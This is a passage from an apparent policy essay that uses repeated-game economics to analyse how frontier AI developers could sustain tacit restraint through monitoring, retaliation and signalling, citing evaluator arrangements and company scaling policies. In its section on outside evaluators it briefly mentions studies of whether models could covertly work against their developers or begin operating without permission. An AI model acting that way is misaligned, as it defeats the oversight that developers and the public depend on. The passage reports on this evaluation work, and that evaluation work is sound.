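|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 0.5 | No false alarms |
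| 80% | 10% | 0.63 | 10 |
| 50% | 10% | 0.77 | 10 |
| 50% | 20% | 0.91 | 5 |
| 50% | 25% | None is high enough | 4 |

With these payoffs, an alarm is useful only if it is more than twice as likely after a defection as after restraint. Many rumours probably fail that test. Even a good alarm will eventually end restraint between two developers that have both kept to it.

Developers can reduce this loss by racing for a while instead of forever, as the firms in Green and Porter's model do. For the second row of the table and a discount factor of 0.9, restraint is worth 20.5 if an alarm starts a permanent race and 27.1 if it starts a two-period race, compared with 30 if there were no false alarms. A one-period race would be too short to deter defection.

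Benchmark jumps are ambiguous in much the same way as a fall in the price. A model may score unexpectedly well because its developer has secretly begun to race, because research from before the lull has paid off, or because AI tools have made the developer's staff more productive. The Indian Express reported that METR attributed most of Anthropic's acceleration to AI and was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused it. So a developer may speed up without deciding to, and a rival that sees only the result cannot tell whether the change was deliberate.

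Leaks have the same weakness. One of Anthropic's unreleased models finished training in September or October 2026, around or after the time Amodei publicly called for a slower pace. A rival that heard about the model but did not know when work on it began might have taken it for a defection. Rivals could also have made the opposite error, believing that OpenAI was still holding back during the three weeks before it announced that it had resumed training.

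The firms in Green and Porter's model all see the same price, but a leak may reach only one AI developer. That developer may then start racing, and its rival, not knowing why, will regard it as the defector.

### What outsiders learn about unreleased models

Developers usually publish a system card, a document on a model's abilities and risks, when they release the model. Some cards also contain clues about internal research. Mowshowitz notes that in the card for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic estimated that AI had sped up its progress by at least 1.5 times. But developers choose when to publish a card, and they may never publish one for a model they keep inside the company.

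The law requires developers to report some information before release, but mostly to governments. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, gives large developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services. They must also send the office summaries of how they assess catastrophic risk from using their models internally. The act exempts these documents from public-records requests and provides only for anonymised annual summaries of incidents. The European Union's AI Act also requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to its AI Office. A secret training run in which nothing goes wrong is not an incident, so these duties would rarely reveal a defection to a regulator, let alone to a rival.

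METR had a closer view for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, because Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models and to private information about trends in the pace of progress. The report came out on 19 May, two months after the assessment ended. It was about whether AI agents inside the companies could begin operating without permission. Its terms made it a poor guide to who was ahead, since the companies could remove or anonymise private information about themselves and METR tried not to invite comparisons between them. Any company could also withdraw without announcing it before approving the use of its information, so a developer missing from such a report may have withdrawn or may never have taken part.

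By late 2026 some evaluators were working inside the companies. Anthropic gave six METR employees office space, company hardware and access to internal systems in October, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November, and Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* describes the agreements in detail.

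| Developer | Evaluator | What it examines | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | METR | Risks, incidents and company practices, with roughly the access of Anthropic's own risk teams | No customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture; Anthropic can require narrow redactions |
| Anthropic | SecureBio | The chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report | Needs approval to publish |
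| OpenAI | Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers | Four months; cannot publish what employees say unless OpenAI attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently |
| OpenAI | METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | First phase covers only that run |
| OpenAI | Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks; cannot publish results about internal-only models |
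| OpenAI | Goodfire | The inner workings of models, to help monitor and debug training | Reports mainly to OpenAI's own researchers |

Anthropic's terms with METR are the strongest. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, and METR can publicly dispute a redaction without revealing what the company removed. Both terms were new. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed Anthropic under an earlier arrangement that allowed it to veto publication, although the company made no redactions.

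Mowshowitz argues that OpenAI's pilots fall well short of the employee-level access that Altman pledged. The evaluators cannot read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, and none is checking whether the company keeps its safety commitments.

The evaluators' independence is also a concern. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic pays Accenture directly for evaluations and runs a joint business group with it. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

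The most serious gap for tacit restraint is in what evaluators may pass on. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic treats details of training and computing power as trade secrets, yet those details would be the clearest evidence of racing. Anthropic also withholds model architecture because evaluators may work for other companies. METR's team may not share its work even with METR colleagues who work with Anthropic on other projects. METR now has staff examining both Anthropic and OpenAI, so it might one day be able to tell each whether the other was holding back, without revealing how either builds its models, but nothing in the published terms gives it that job.

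METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) came from a separate project with extensive access to private data. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. But he argued that disclosure risked "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster", as ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports.

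McCandlish's argument is strong for methods but weaker for speed. To respond to Anthropic's pace, a rival needs to know how fast Anthropic is advancing, but doesn't need to know its methods. METR's conclusion that progress had roughly doubled in speed is the kind of information that could support restraint.

Companies may slant even that fact in their own reports. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report. The public version put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. In the private version, the company's central estimate was just below two. The company thought it plausible that the true figure was higher, but considered its estimate more likely too high than too low. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026)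 also found it plausible that Anthropic's mid-July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold, though it agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them was low.

OpenAI went further in one respect on 22 November, when its chief scientist published internal measurements of perplexity in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts the next piece of text. Pachocki acknowledged that publishing the figures gave competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand". On OpenAI's logarithmic scale, where lower is better, GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, GPT-4 about 0.91 and a recent model about 0.76, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*. No other developer had released comparable figures.

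Perplexity captures only pretraining. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, observes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar scores despite almost three years of progress between them. A rival that watched only this number would have thought OpenAI had made no progress. Scores are also hard to compare between companies, because they depend on the training data and on how each company's system splits text into pieces.

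Employees can reveal what official reports leave out, but they take a risk in doing so. OpenAI fired three safety researchers in the autumn of 2026, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believed they were fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputed this. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. If so, employees would be a less reliable source, regardless of why the three were fired. California's act protects certain employees who report serious dangers to the authorities or to responsible people inside the company, but it does not protect telling a competitor about a training run.

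### When openness helps and when it harms

Some of the best evidence that openness can support tacit restraint comes from the Danish concrete market. In 1993 Denmark's competition authority began publishing the prices that individual firms actually charged for two grades of ready-mixed concrete in three regions, hoping to increase competition. Albæk, Møllgaard and Overgaard (1997), in *Government-Assisted Oligopoly Coordination? A Concrete Case*, found that average prices rose by 15 to 20 per cent within a year. They concluded that neither an economic upturn nor a shortage of capacity explained much of the increase. Prices probably rose because publication exposed the confidential discounts that firms had been using to undercut one another.

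The authority wanted to prevent restraint but seems to have encouraged it. Someone who wants AI developers to hold back might therefore copy its method and have an outside body collect regular figures for each company. But the study covers one small industry, and concrete prices, like petrol prices, are far easier to compare and match than research progress.

Openness looks worse in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman. In the paper's model, teams compete to build AI first, and each can sacrifice safety for speed. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, and the chance of a disaster is 1 minus the winner's safety.

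Suppose two teams each have a capability equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, and each regards the other's victory as no better than a disaster. If neither team knows its own capability or its rival's, both choose a safety level of 1/2, and the risk is 50 per cent. If they know both capabilities, the stronger team can choose a safety level no higher than its lead, because otherwise the weaker team could win by taking more risk. The average lead is 1/3, so the average risk rises to 67 per cent. Knowing both capabilities makes the outcome safer only if the lead is greater than 1/2, which happens a quarter of the time.

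So the effect of information depends on how unequal the rivals are. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2024) also studies how incomplete information about unequal capabilities affects investment in safety.

The teams in Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model choose only once, so they can't use what they learn to reassure or punish each other. The Danish concrete firms could, because they competed repeatedly. The Danish figures showed what each firm was doing, whereas the teams learn how close the race is. A developer that learns its rival is still pacing has a reason to keep pacing, but one that learns it is only slightly behind may be tempted to sprint. Most published measures of AI progress, including perplexity, reveal both what a rival is doing and how close the race is.

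Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin* raises a subtler objection, using a model in which a firm that stops can never restart and its rival learns of the stop only after a random delay. If the news travels too slowly, racing until disaster becomes an equilibrium. Faster news generally helps. When it is fast enough, the race always ends, and the firms overshoot their stopping point only slightly. But each firm would rather stop second, since it could keep advancing after the other had stopped.

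This temptation can destroy restraint if the firms hardly trust each other. Suppose each firm sees only about an 8 per cent chance that the other is rational, and that an irrational firm never stops. With the values Fudenberg and Koh use in their charts, a safe joint stop is worth 10 to each firm. The table shows the expected value of a firm's options, given these doubts.

| Average delay before news of a stop | Stop at once, if a rational rival does too | Wait for proof that the rival has stopped | Stop first and hope the rival follows | Race forever | Result |
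|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.51 | 1.46 | 0.89 | 1.18 | Rational firms can stop together |
| 1 | 1.51 | 1.65 | 1.07 | 1.18 | Both race until disaster |
| 0.5 | 1.51 | 1.75 | 1.20 | 1.18 | Racing forever is no longer an equilibrium |

When the average delay falls from 3 to 1, each firm does better by waiting for proof that the other has stopped than by stopping at once, so neither wants to go first. When the delay falls to 0.5, firms learn of a stop quickly enough to make stopping first worthwhile.

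In this example, faster news does this harm only if each firm believes there is a chance of about 7 to 12 per cent that its rival is rational. Such low trust may be less far-fetched than it sounds, because a rival that dismisses the danger would keep racing just as an irrational one would.

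## Retaliation and whether it is credible

A developer has little to fear from discovery if its rivals do not respond. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, rivals retaliate by racing, but real developers could also respond in ways that do not make AI more dangerous.

### What a developer can do to a rival that defects

The times in the table are rough estimates.

| Response | Time to take effect | Who else it hurts |
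|---|---|---|
| Resume racing | Weeks to restart training, months to improve released models | The developer itself and the public, through greater danger |
| Release a held-back model | Days or weeks, if the model is finished | Users and outsiders, if the model is unsafe |
| Cut prices | A day | The developer's own revenue, and smaller competitors |
| Hire the rival's staff | Weeks or months | The public, if the staff who leave worked on safety |
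| Withdraw access to models | Hours to months, depending on the contract | Customers who use the rival's products |
| Denounce the rival | Hours | Other developers, if the public comes to distrust them all |
| Back regulation | Months or years | Every developer that the law covers |

Developers have done all of these things, but no developer is known to have done any of them to punish a rival for abandoning restraint. When OpenAI restarted training in October 2026, for example, it said it had finished its repairs.

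Google's announcement of Bard, 68 days after ChatGPT came out, comes closest to releasing a held-back model in retaliation, but Google was protecting its search business. OpenAI is now holding back a model, GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) gives it as an example of a model that needs "more time to meet our safety standards". Releasing it would be a poor way to punish a rival, because OpenAI's own customers might be the first to suffer.

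In August 2026 OpenAI announced it would stop supplying its models to Cursor, a coding tool, and proposed a shutoff date 76 days away. SpaceX, which owns the rival developer xAI, had just bought Cursor, and OpenAI presented its decision as a response to that purchase, not to the speed of anyone's research. A year earlier, WIRED reported that Anthropic had cut off OpenAI's access to Claude. Anthropic said OpenAI's staff had broken its terms of service.

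Price cuts and hiring also have ordinary commercial motives. In May 2024, within weeks of the Chinese developer DeepSeek launching a very cheap model, Alibaba and Baidu sharply cut the prices of several of their own to keep their customers. Meta hired researchers away from OpenAI and other rivals in 2025 to catch up.

Researchers have at least criticised rival developers in public for carelessness. In July 2025, researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic, speaking for themselves and not for their employers, criticised xAI for releasing its model Grok 4 without a system card. xAI published one the next month, though it may have planned to do so anyway.

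Regulation is too slow to punish a defection during a lull of a few weeks. Anthropic, for instance, plans to finish a policy framework on the pace of development by 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026). A law would also bind the developer that asked for it, so it is better suited to preventing future defections than to punishing one that has already happened.

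Customers can do some of the punishing. In early 2026 Anthropic refused to let the American government use its models for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance, and the Defense Department stopped using Claude. Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* reports that OpenAI announced a deal to supply models for classified networks within hours. Over the next few days, Anthropic's app rose to the top of Apple's download charts. The dispute was about how the military could use AI, not how fast companies develop it, but it suggests that a company can profit from a rival's refusal almost immediately and that the public may reward the company that refused. Punishment by customers adds no danger, but developers cannot count on it.

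American competition law discourages companies from spelling out their threats. In *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, Felstead (2026) explains that courts may treat a joint pause as an illegal agreement to restrict output, and that agreed consequences for defection would help prove that an agreement existed. A company that decides alone whether to pause runs little legal risk. But if it keeps its threats vague to be safe, rivals may not take them seriously.

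### When a threat to race is believable

In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a developer that threatens to race if its rival does has good reason to carry out the threat. But when racing can cause a disaster that ends everyone's profits, the developer that retaliates also endangers itself, so its rival may suspect that it is bluffing.

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh show when the threat is credible. Their Proposition 3 covers two firms that start level with each other, exactly at the safety threshold, and see each other's moves immediately. They assume that a firm's own progress raises its profit at a rate of at least α, that its rival's progress never raises its profit, and that the hazard never exceeds (1 − g)α, where g is the speed of safety work. Permanent pacing can then be an equilibrium if and only if each firm values pacing together at least as much as racing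 together, at every level of capability they will reach. Grim trigger sustains this equilibrium, with both firms pacing until either departs and then both racing forever.

The threat of retaliation is credible if the hazard never exceeds the cutoff that determined whether a leader would slow down alone against a racing rival. Under that condition, a firm never gains by slowing down once a race has begun, so it will keep racing. A would-be defector can work this out in advance.

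The table uses the earlier example, in which α is 2, β is 1, g is 1/2 and r is 3, with a constant hazard above the threshold. The limit (1 − g)α is then 1. The fourth column shows a firm that has a lead of 0.1, slows until its racing rival catches up, and then races too. All values are per unit of the firm's current profit.

| Hazard | Pacing together | Racing | Slowing for a while against a racing rival | Is the threat to race forever credible? |
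|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.400 | 0.417 | 0.379 | Yes, but it deters nobody, because racing is worth more than pacing |
| 0.8 | 0.400 | 0.357 | 0.346 | Yes, and it sustains pacing |
| 1.1 | 0.400 | 0.323 | 0.327 | No, because a firm that is ahead would rather slow down |

At a hazard of 0.8, each firm in a race loses about 11 per cent of the value of pacing. This mild penalty is enough to deter defection if the rival responds at once, because the defector then gains almost nothing. It may not be enough if the defection stays hidden for long.

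With a constant hazard, the limit above which the threat is no longer credible is also the point at which firms no longer need it. In Fudenberg and Koh's basic model, where profits grow at constant rates, pacing is still an equilibrium above that limit because each firm has enough reason to avoid the danger without any threat.

In the basic model, the threat to race forever is credible as long as the effective hazard is no higher than (1 − g)α, because racing forever is then an equilibrium. If the hazard keeps rising as firms move further above the threshold, it may eventually exceed any limit, and Proposition 3 no longer applies.

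The model may also understate the danger of retaliation. In it, a follower adds no danger, so a firm that responds to a defection by racing does not increase the risk the defector has already created. It does give up the chance for both firms to return to pacing. Real developers can each have their own accidents, so a second racer probably does add danger. A responsible company might therefore decide not to retaliate even when its profits would justify it, and a rival that knew this would have less to fear.

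### What companies have said they would do

Several developers have published rules for responding to less careful rivals. These are conditional strategies, in which a developer's choice depends on what others have done. But the rules mostly concern safeguards, so a rival that secretly trained faster while keeping strong safeguards might not trigger any of them.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, published in April 2025, allows OpenAI to "adjust accordingly the level of safeguards that we require in that capability area" if another developer creates or releases a system with dangerous capabilities but without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first "rigorously confirm" that this has happened and conclude that the change "does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm". It must also acknowledge the change publicly and keep its own safeguards "at a level more protective than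 the other AI developer". In its announcement, OpenAI summarised the response as "we may adjust our requirements", and Fortune (2025) reported that this line drew criticism.

The rule does more to let OpenAI follow a defector than to deter one. A careless rival might lose some customers if OpenAI's products became less restrictive, but it would also stand out less. OpenAI promises to stay somewhat more careful than the rival, which limits how far standards can fall in one step. If two companies applied the rule to each other, neither could use it to undercut the other, because each would have to stay the stricter of the two.

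Whether following adds much risk depends on the kind of danger. A criminal who wants help with a weapon needs only one unguarded model, so a second may change little. But each careless developer adds to the risk of accidents. If each independently had a 5 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe in a year, a second would raise the total from 5 to almost 10 per cent. Applied strictly, OpenAI's condition about overall risk should then rule out following. That condition may change, since Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reported in August 2026 that OpenAI was rewriting the framework.

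Anthropic once promised to pause training if its models' capabilities outpaced its safety measures, whatever its rivals did. Version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, made the company's main commitments to delay depend on its competitors. These commitments apply to "highly capable" models, which Anthropic defined at the time as able to compress two years of recent AI progress into one.

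If Anthropic is clearly ahead in building such a model, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. This commitment lasts "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". If Anthropic has strong evidence that all competitors at this level can make such an argument, it will delay until it can "meet or exceed the overall risk reduction posture of these competitors".

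Together, the two commitments resemble the pacing equilibrium in Fudenberg and Koh's model. Anthropic slows down while it leads, and stays careful after its rivals catch up if they are careful too. A rival that catches up carelessly can no longer count on Anthropic to be careful. This may deter a company that wants Anthropic to hold back, but not one that expects to win the race or thinks the danger is slight. And since the commitment to match competitors' safety measures applies only if all competitors at the frontier have strong ones, one careless company could release Anthropic from matching the others.

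Anthropic's own explanation sounded more like permission to go ahead. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, as saying that unilateral commitments did not make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". But if Anthropic justifies going ahead largely by pointing to the risk that others already pose, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to guard its public mission, must both approve the decision. Anthropic must also explain how its rivals' models compare with its own and what it has done to encourage regulation.

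Anthropic decides for itself whether it still has a significant lead. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research institute GovAI, describes a similar weakness in the old policy. Declaring that a model had reached a dangerous capability would have triggered costly precautions or a pause, so Anthropic had an incentive not to declare it. Under the new policy, a company eager to resume development could be too quick to believe that its rivals had caught up.

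Anthropic softened the conditions in April 2026 by adding that it might pause in other circumstances. The July version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* says the company would "strongly consider pausing" to make its models safer even where its commitments do not require it. This gives Anthropic more room to be cautious on its own, as with the pretraining delay it announced in November. It also weakens any threat to retaliate, because a rival that breaks away cannot be sure Anthropic will respond by speeding up.

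Anthropic later made a more direct offer in an essay on AI systems that design their own successors. As Felstead quotes it, the company expected that it "would slow down or temporarily pause" if other developers near the frontier "also did so in a verifiable manner". This is a promise to match other developers' restraint, without a threat to punish those who don't hold back. It could reassure rivals in a stag hunt, but in a prisoner's dilemma it would work only if they also believed Anthropic would stop holding back once one of them defected.

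Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework has the loosest condition. In the 2025 versions, the company said that whether it adopted the protocols might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones. It did not specify how many would have to do so, or how far it would relax its own precautions if they did not, so a rival could hardly predict the consequences of defecting.

Rules like these also work only if others believe a company will keep them. Mowshowitz argues in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic broke promises people had relied on and so made future coordination between developers harder, although he credits the company with announcing the change in advance. The damage may extend to threats, since a company that revised a hard-to-keep promise under pressure might also back away from a threat that was hard to carry out.

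### Retaliation when players make mistakes

Developers can also retaliate against a rival that did nothing wrong, or that broke its restraint by mistake. *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive* (Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber, 2012) studied the second problem in an experiment with 384 people playing repeated prisoner's dilemmas. In the main versions, a computer reversed each player's choice one time in eight. Players saw their partner's actual move but not the intended one. After each round there was a 7/8 chance of another, so a game lasted eight rounds on average. A player who cooperated gave the partner a benefit between 1.5 and 4 times as large as what the player gave up.

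Grim trigger does badly in these conditions. Each choice has a one-in-eight chance of going wrong, so at least one of the two goes wrong in 1 − (7/8)² = 23 per cent of rounds, and two grim-trigger players can expect an error to end their cooperation after about four rounds. People cooperated in roughly a third of rounds when the benefit was only 1.5 times the cost, a ratio at which cooperation was not an equilibrium. They cooperated in roughly half of rounds or more when the benefit was at least twice the cost and cooperation could be an equilibrium.

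In the versions where cooperation could be an equilibrium, the successful strategies were lenient, meaning that players using them did not retaliate for a first defection. Many were also forgiving, meaning that players tried to return to cooperation after retaliating. Leniency works because accidental defections rarely happen twice in a row. If a player waits for two consecutive defections before retaliating, a partner who always means to cooperate will appear to have defected twice in only one pair of rounds out of 64.

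Developers might learn from this not to abandon restraint over one suspicious benchmark score, but a rival can exploit leniency. With the payoffs used earlier, a developer that knew its rival would retaliate only after two defections in a row could defect every other period. It would alternate between earning 5 and 3, averaging 4 instead of 3. Players in the experiment could also recover from losing a round, while a developer that overlooks a single secret training run may find its rival far ahead. A developer could compromise by responding to a first suspicion with questions or public criticism, and racing only if the evidence grew stronger.

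### Why rivals may call off a punishment

Another problem for grim trigger is that both firms have reason to forgive a defection. After A defects, A and B would each earn 1 per period by racing but 3 by returning to restraint. If A expects B to forgive it, A can earn 5 by defecting and then propose a return to restraint, so the threat no longer deters it. Shared danger gives both firms a similar reason to stop racing. In Fudenberg and Koh's example, at a hazard of 0.8, two level firms at the threshold could each gain about 12 per cent by returning to pacing.

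Farrell and Maskin (1989) developed this objection in *Renegotiation in Repeated Games*. They rule out any equilibrium in which all players would at some point prefer to switch to another course of play that the equilibrium already contains. Grim trigger fails this test because both players would rather go back to cooperating than carry out the punishment.

A punishment can be credible if the player who imposes it benefits from it. Suppose that after A defects, A must hold back for one period while B races, and then both return to restraint. A earns 0 in that period and B earns 5, so B has no reason to let A off. A loses as much as it would under tit for tat, so the punishment deters A at the same discount factor δ, about 0.67 or more. A must also be willing to accept the punishment. If A refuses and races, it earns 1 instead of 0, but this delays the punishment and the return to restraint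 by a period. Accepting is better if 3δ ≥ 1, which means a δ of about 0.33 or more, so a developer patient enough to be deterred is also patient enough to comply.

For AI developers, this would mean that a company that had broken away would wait for its rivals to catch up. The pacing equilibrium has much the same form. Fudenberg and Koh find that when profits grow at constant rates and firms see each other's moves immediately, pacing works under exactly the same condition as grim trigger. Firms that can respond at once therefore gain nothing by threatening to race forever.

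Rivals might also find it harder to call off a race than the objection assumes. They would have to trust each other soon after one of them had broken that trust, and competition law discourages them from discussing terms. By then, they may also have committed money and staff to new training runs. These obstacles might keep grim trigger credible, but they could also keep developers racing after a false alarm.

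A defector will accept a wait only if its lead is short, as with the leaders in the earlier example. Rivals that want to restore restraint therefore have to respond before the defector gets too far ahead.

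## Signalling restraint without making an agreement

A developer willing to hold back has to convince its rivals of this, since they can see little of its work. It can say so, or it can give up something valuable. Its rivals must then judge whether a developer that intended to race would have said or done the same.

### When a promise carries information

Economists call a message cheap talk if the sender gives up nothing by sending it and it binds nobody. Cheap talk works well when speaker and listener want the same thing. Two friends who have lost each other in a city can believe each other about where to meet, because neither gains by lying.

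In a stag hunt, both developers do best under joint restraint, but the economist Robert Aumann argued in *Nash Equilibria Are Not Self-Enforcing* (1990) that even there a promise to cooperate may tell the listener nothing. In his example, each player gets 9 if both cooperate and 7 if both defect. If only one defects, that player gets 8 and the other gets 0. A player who plans to cooperate gets 9 rather than 0 if the other cooperates, and a player who plans to defect gets 8 rather than 7. Both would therefore promise to cooperate, so the promise doesn't show what the speaker plans to do. The listener should cooperate only if already at least 7/8 sure that the speaker will.

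The stag hunt between developers A and B has the same feature. If A intends to race, it gets 2 when B holds back and 1 when B races, so it wants B to believe that A will hold back.

A promise would be informative if racing alone were worse than racing together. Suppose the first company to break away attracted all the public anger, so that racing alone was worth only 0.5. A developer that intended to race would then want its rival to race too, and would have no reason to promise restraint. Such cases are probably rare. In Fudenberg and Koh's models, a firm's profit always falls as its rival's capability rises, so each firm has a commercial reason to want the other to hold back, whatever it plans to do itself.

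People trust such promises more than Aumann's argument suggests they should. Gary Charness tested this argument in *Self-Serving Cheap Talk* (2000) and found that players mostly cooperated when one of them could send a message before choosing. They cooperated much less when the sender chose first and then sent the message. AI companies plan large training runs months ahead, so their public statements may often resemble messages sent after the choice.

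Talk can also help developers settle on one form of restraint, which they need to do because they could hold back in many ways. This problem does not arise in Aumann's example, where the players have only one way to cooperate. A public proposal can create the focal point that Schelling thought silent rivals had to find for themselves, even if it does not prove that the speaker will respect it.

### Tying hands and sinking costs

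In *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (1997), the political scientist James Fearon distinguished two ways for a government to make its intentions believable. It can tie its hands by arranging to suffer later if it goes back on its word, as when a leader makes a public threat and may lose voters' support by backing down. It can also sink costs by spending resources now that it will not get back whatever it does later, as when it mobilises troops.

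Suppose A promises to hold back, and breaking the promise would lower its payoff by 3 through lost staff, customers and political goodwill. In the prisoner's dilemma, racing alone is now worth 2 to A instead of 5. If B makes the same promise, the game becomes the stag hunt, in which reassurance is enough for both to hold back.

A's promise must lapse if B races. Otherwise, once B raced, A would get 0 by holding back and −2 by racing, so it would hold back, and B could safely race and get 5. Developers therefore have good reason to make only conditional promises, but a developer can often decide for itself whether the condition still holds.

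Sinking costs is a less reliable way to signal restraint than it sounds. Suppose that developer A pays for a signal before either developer chooses whether to race, and that developer B will race unless A convinces it that A will hold back.

| What A intends | A's payoff if B doubts it and both race | A's payoff if B believes it | Most that A would pay to be believed |
|---|---|---|---|
| To hold back | 1 | 3 | 2 |
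| To race | 1 | 5 | 4 |

A developer that intends to race has more to gain from convincing rivals that it will hold back, so it will spend more to do so. A large donation to safety research therefore proves little. A sunk cost is convincing only if it hurts a racer more than a developer that means to hold back. Moving researchers from capabilities to safety may meet this test, because a racer needs those people. If the move lowers a restrained developer's payoff by 1 and a racer's by 4.5, only the restrained developer will make it.

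Fearon found that leaders do better on average by tying their hands than by sinking costs, although tying hands also makes war more likely. A developer that had publicly vowed to race if a rival did could likewise end up racing because of a false alarm.

Imbrie, Daniels and Toner (2023) applied these ideas to AI in *Decoding Intentions*, a report from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University. They added two kinds of cost to Fearon's two. Installment costs fall due over time and cannot be recovered. The signaller incurs reducible costs at the start but can offset them later through its actions.

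"Decoding Intentions", a 2023 paper co-written by Helen Toner, treats Anthropic's delay in releasing Claude as an installment cost. Anthropic gave up possible revenue by holding the model back until another company had released a comparable one, and the paper argues that this made its commitment to safety more believable. It contrasts the delay with the corner-cutting that ChatGPT's release seemed to have set off at other companies. Toner was on OpenAI's board at the time, and Sam Altman complained to her about the comparison.

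They also thought Anthropic had weakened its signal by explaining the delay in the middle of a long document on its website, where few people noticed it. The timing was a greater problem for tacit restraint. Anthropic published the explanation in 2023, after ChatGPT had come out, so it could not have reassured OpenAI in November 2022, when OpenAI's executives were worried that rivals would release a chatbot first.

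### What the companies offered in 2026

The table lists the main statements of 2026. Its last column is a judgement about reputation and politics, because none of the statements specified a penalty.

| Statement | What it offered | Condition | Cost of breaking it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hassabis and Amodei at Davos, January | A preference for a pause | Every competitor pauses too | Almost none |
| Employees' letter, July | Support for building ways to slow AI | Slowing only if it becomes necessary | Almost none for the companies |
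| Amodei's essay, 12 September: evaluators | Employee-like access for outside evaluators | None | An obvious broken promise |
| Amodei's essay, 12 September: pace | Common limits on the rate of progress | Coordination across the industry | Small, because it set no limit |
| Altman's reply | The same access for evaluators, and agreement that pacing is necessary | None stated | Obvious for evaluators, small for pace |
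| Musk's and Hassabis's replies | Approval of the essay or its direction | None stated | Almost none |
| Altman and Brockman, 30 November | Limits on how far AI may surpass people | Developers agree on the limits | Small until they set a limit |

The exchange at the World Economic Forum in Davos was close to pure cheap talk. Hassabis and Amodei were answering a hypothetical question about what they would do if every competitor paused. Fudenberg and Koh quote Amodei as adding that it was "very hard to have an enforceable agreement". A chief executive who hoped rivals would slow down while his own company went ahead could have given the same answers.

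By June both companies were asking for the means to slow down. Anthropic made the conditional offer to pause described in the section on retaliation. According to Felstead, it said a pause would have to include well-resourced developers in several countries, and somebody would have to decide what started and ended it. A few days later, Altman and his chief scientist proposed an international body that could slow frontier development when necessary. The Decoder's *OpenAI now says "entirely automating everything is not the future we want"* notes that this was in tension with one of OpenAI's stated goals, building an automated AI researcher. Neither company could break its word until the verification or international body it wanted existed.

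In the July letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, 1,178 employees of companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta asked the American government to support international work on mechanisms for slowing frontier AI if necessary, according to Inc. Russia. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the initiative. The letter asked for much less than the open letter of 2023, which called on every developer to stop training its most powerful models for six months. Felstead points out that tens of thousands of people signed the earlier letter and that no developer paused.

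The employees' letter may matter more as a way of tying hands. If a company races after hundreds of its own staff have publicly asked for ways to slow down, it risks resignations and leaks. Amodei's November essay gives some idea of how strong this pressure can be. When someone joins Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few people have done so, he writes, those companies become much more interested in the practice. If he is right, a company that abandoned such a practice would also have trouble keeping the people the practice had attracted. However, he was describing his own company's strategy, and he named no specific practice or competitor.

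In his September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators whatever its rivals did. He also proposed limits on the pace of development, as a second step that needed the whole industry. He wrote that some useful forms of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need the government's support, and that pacing did not mean halting training.

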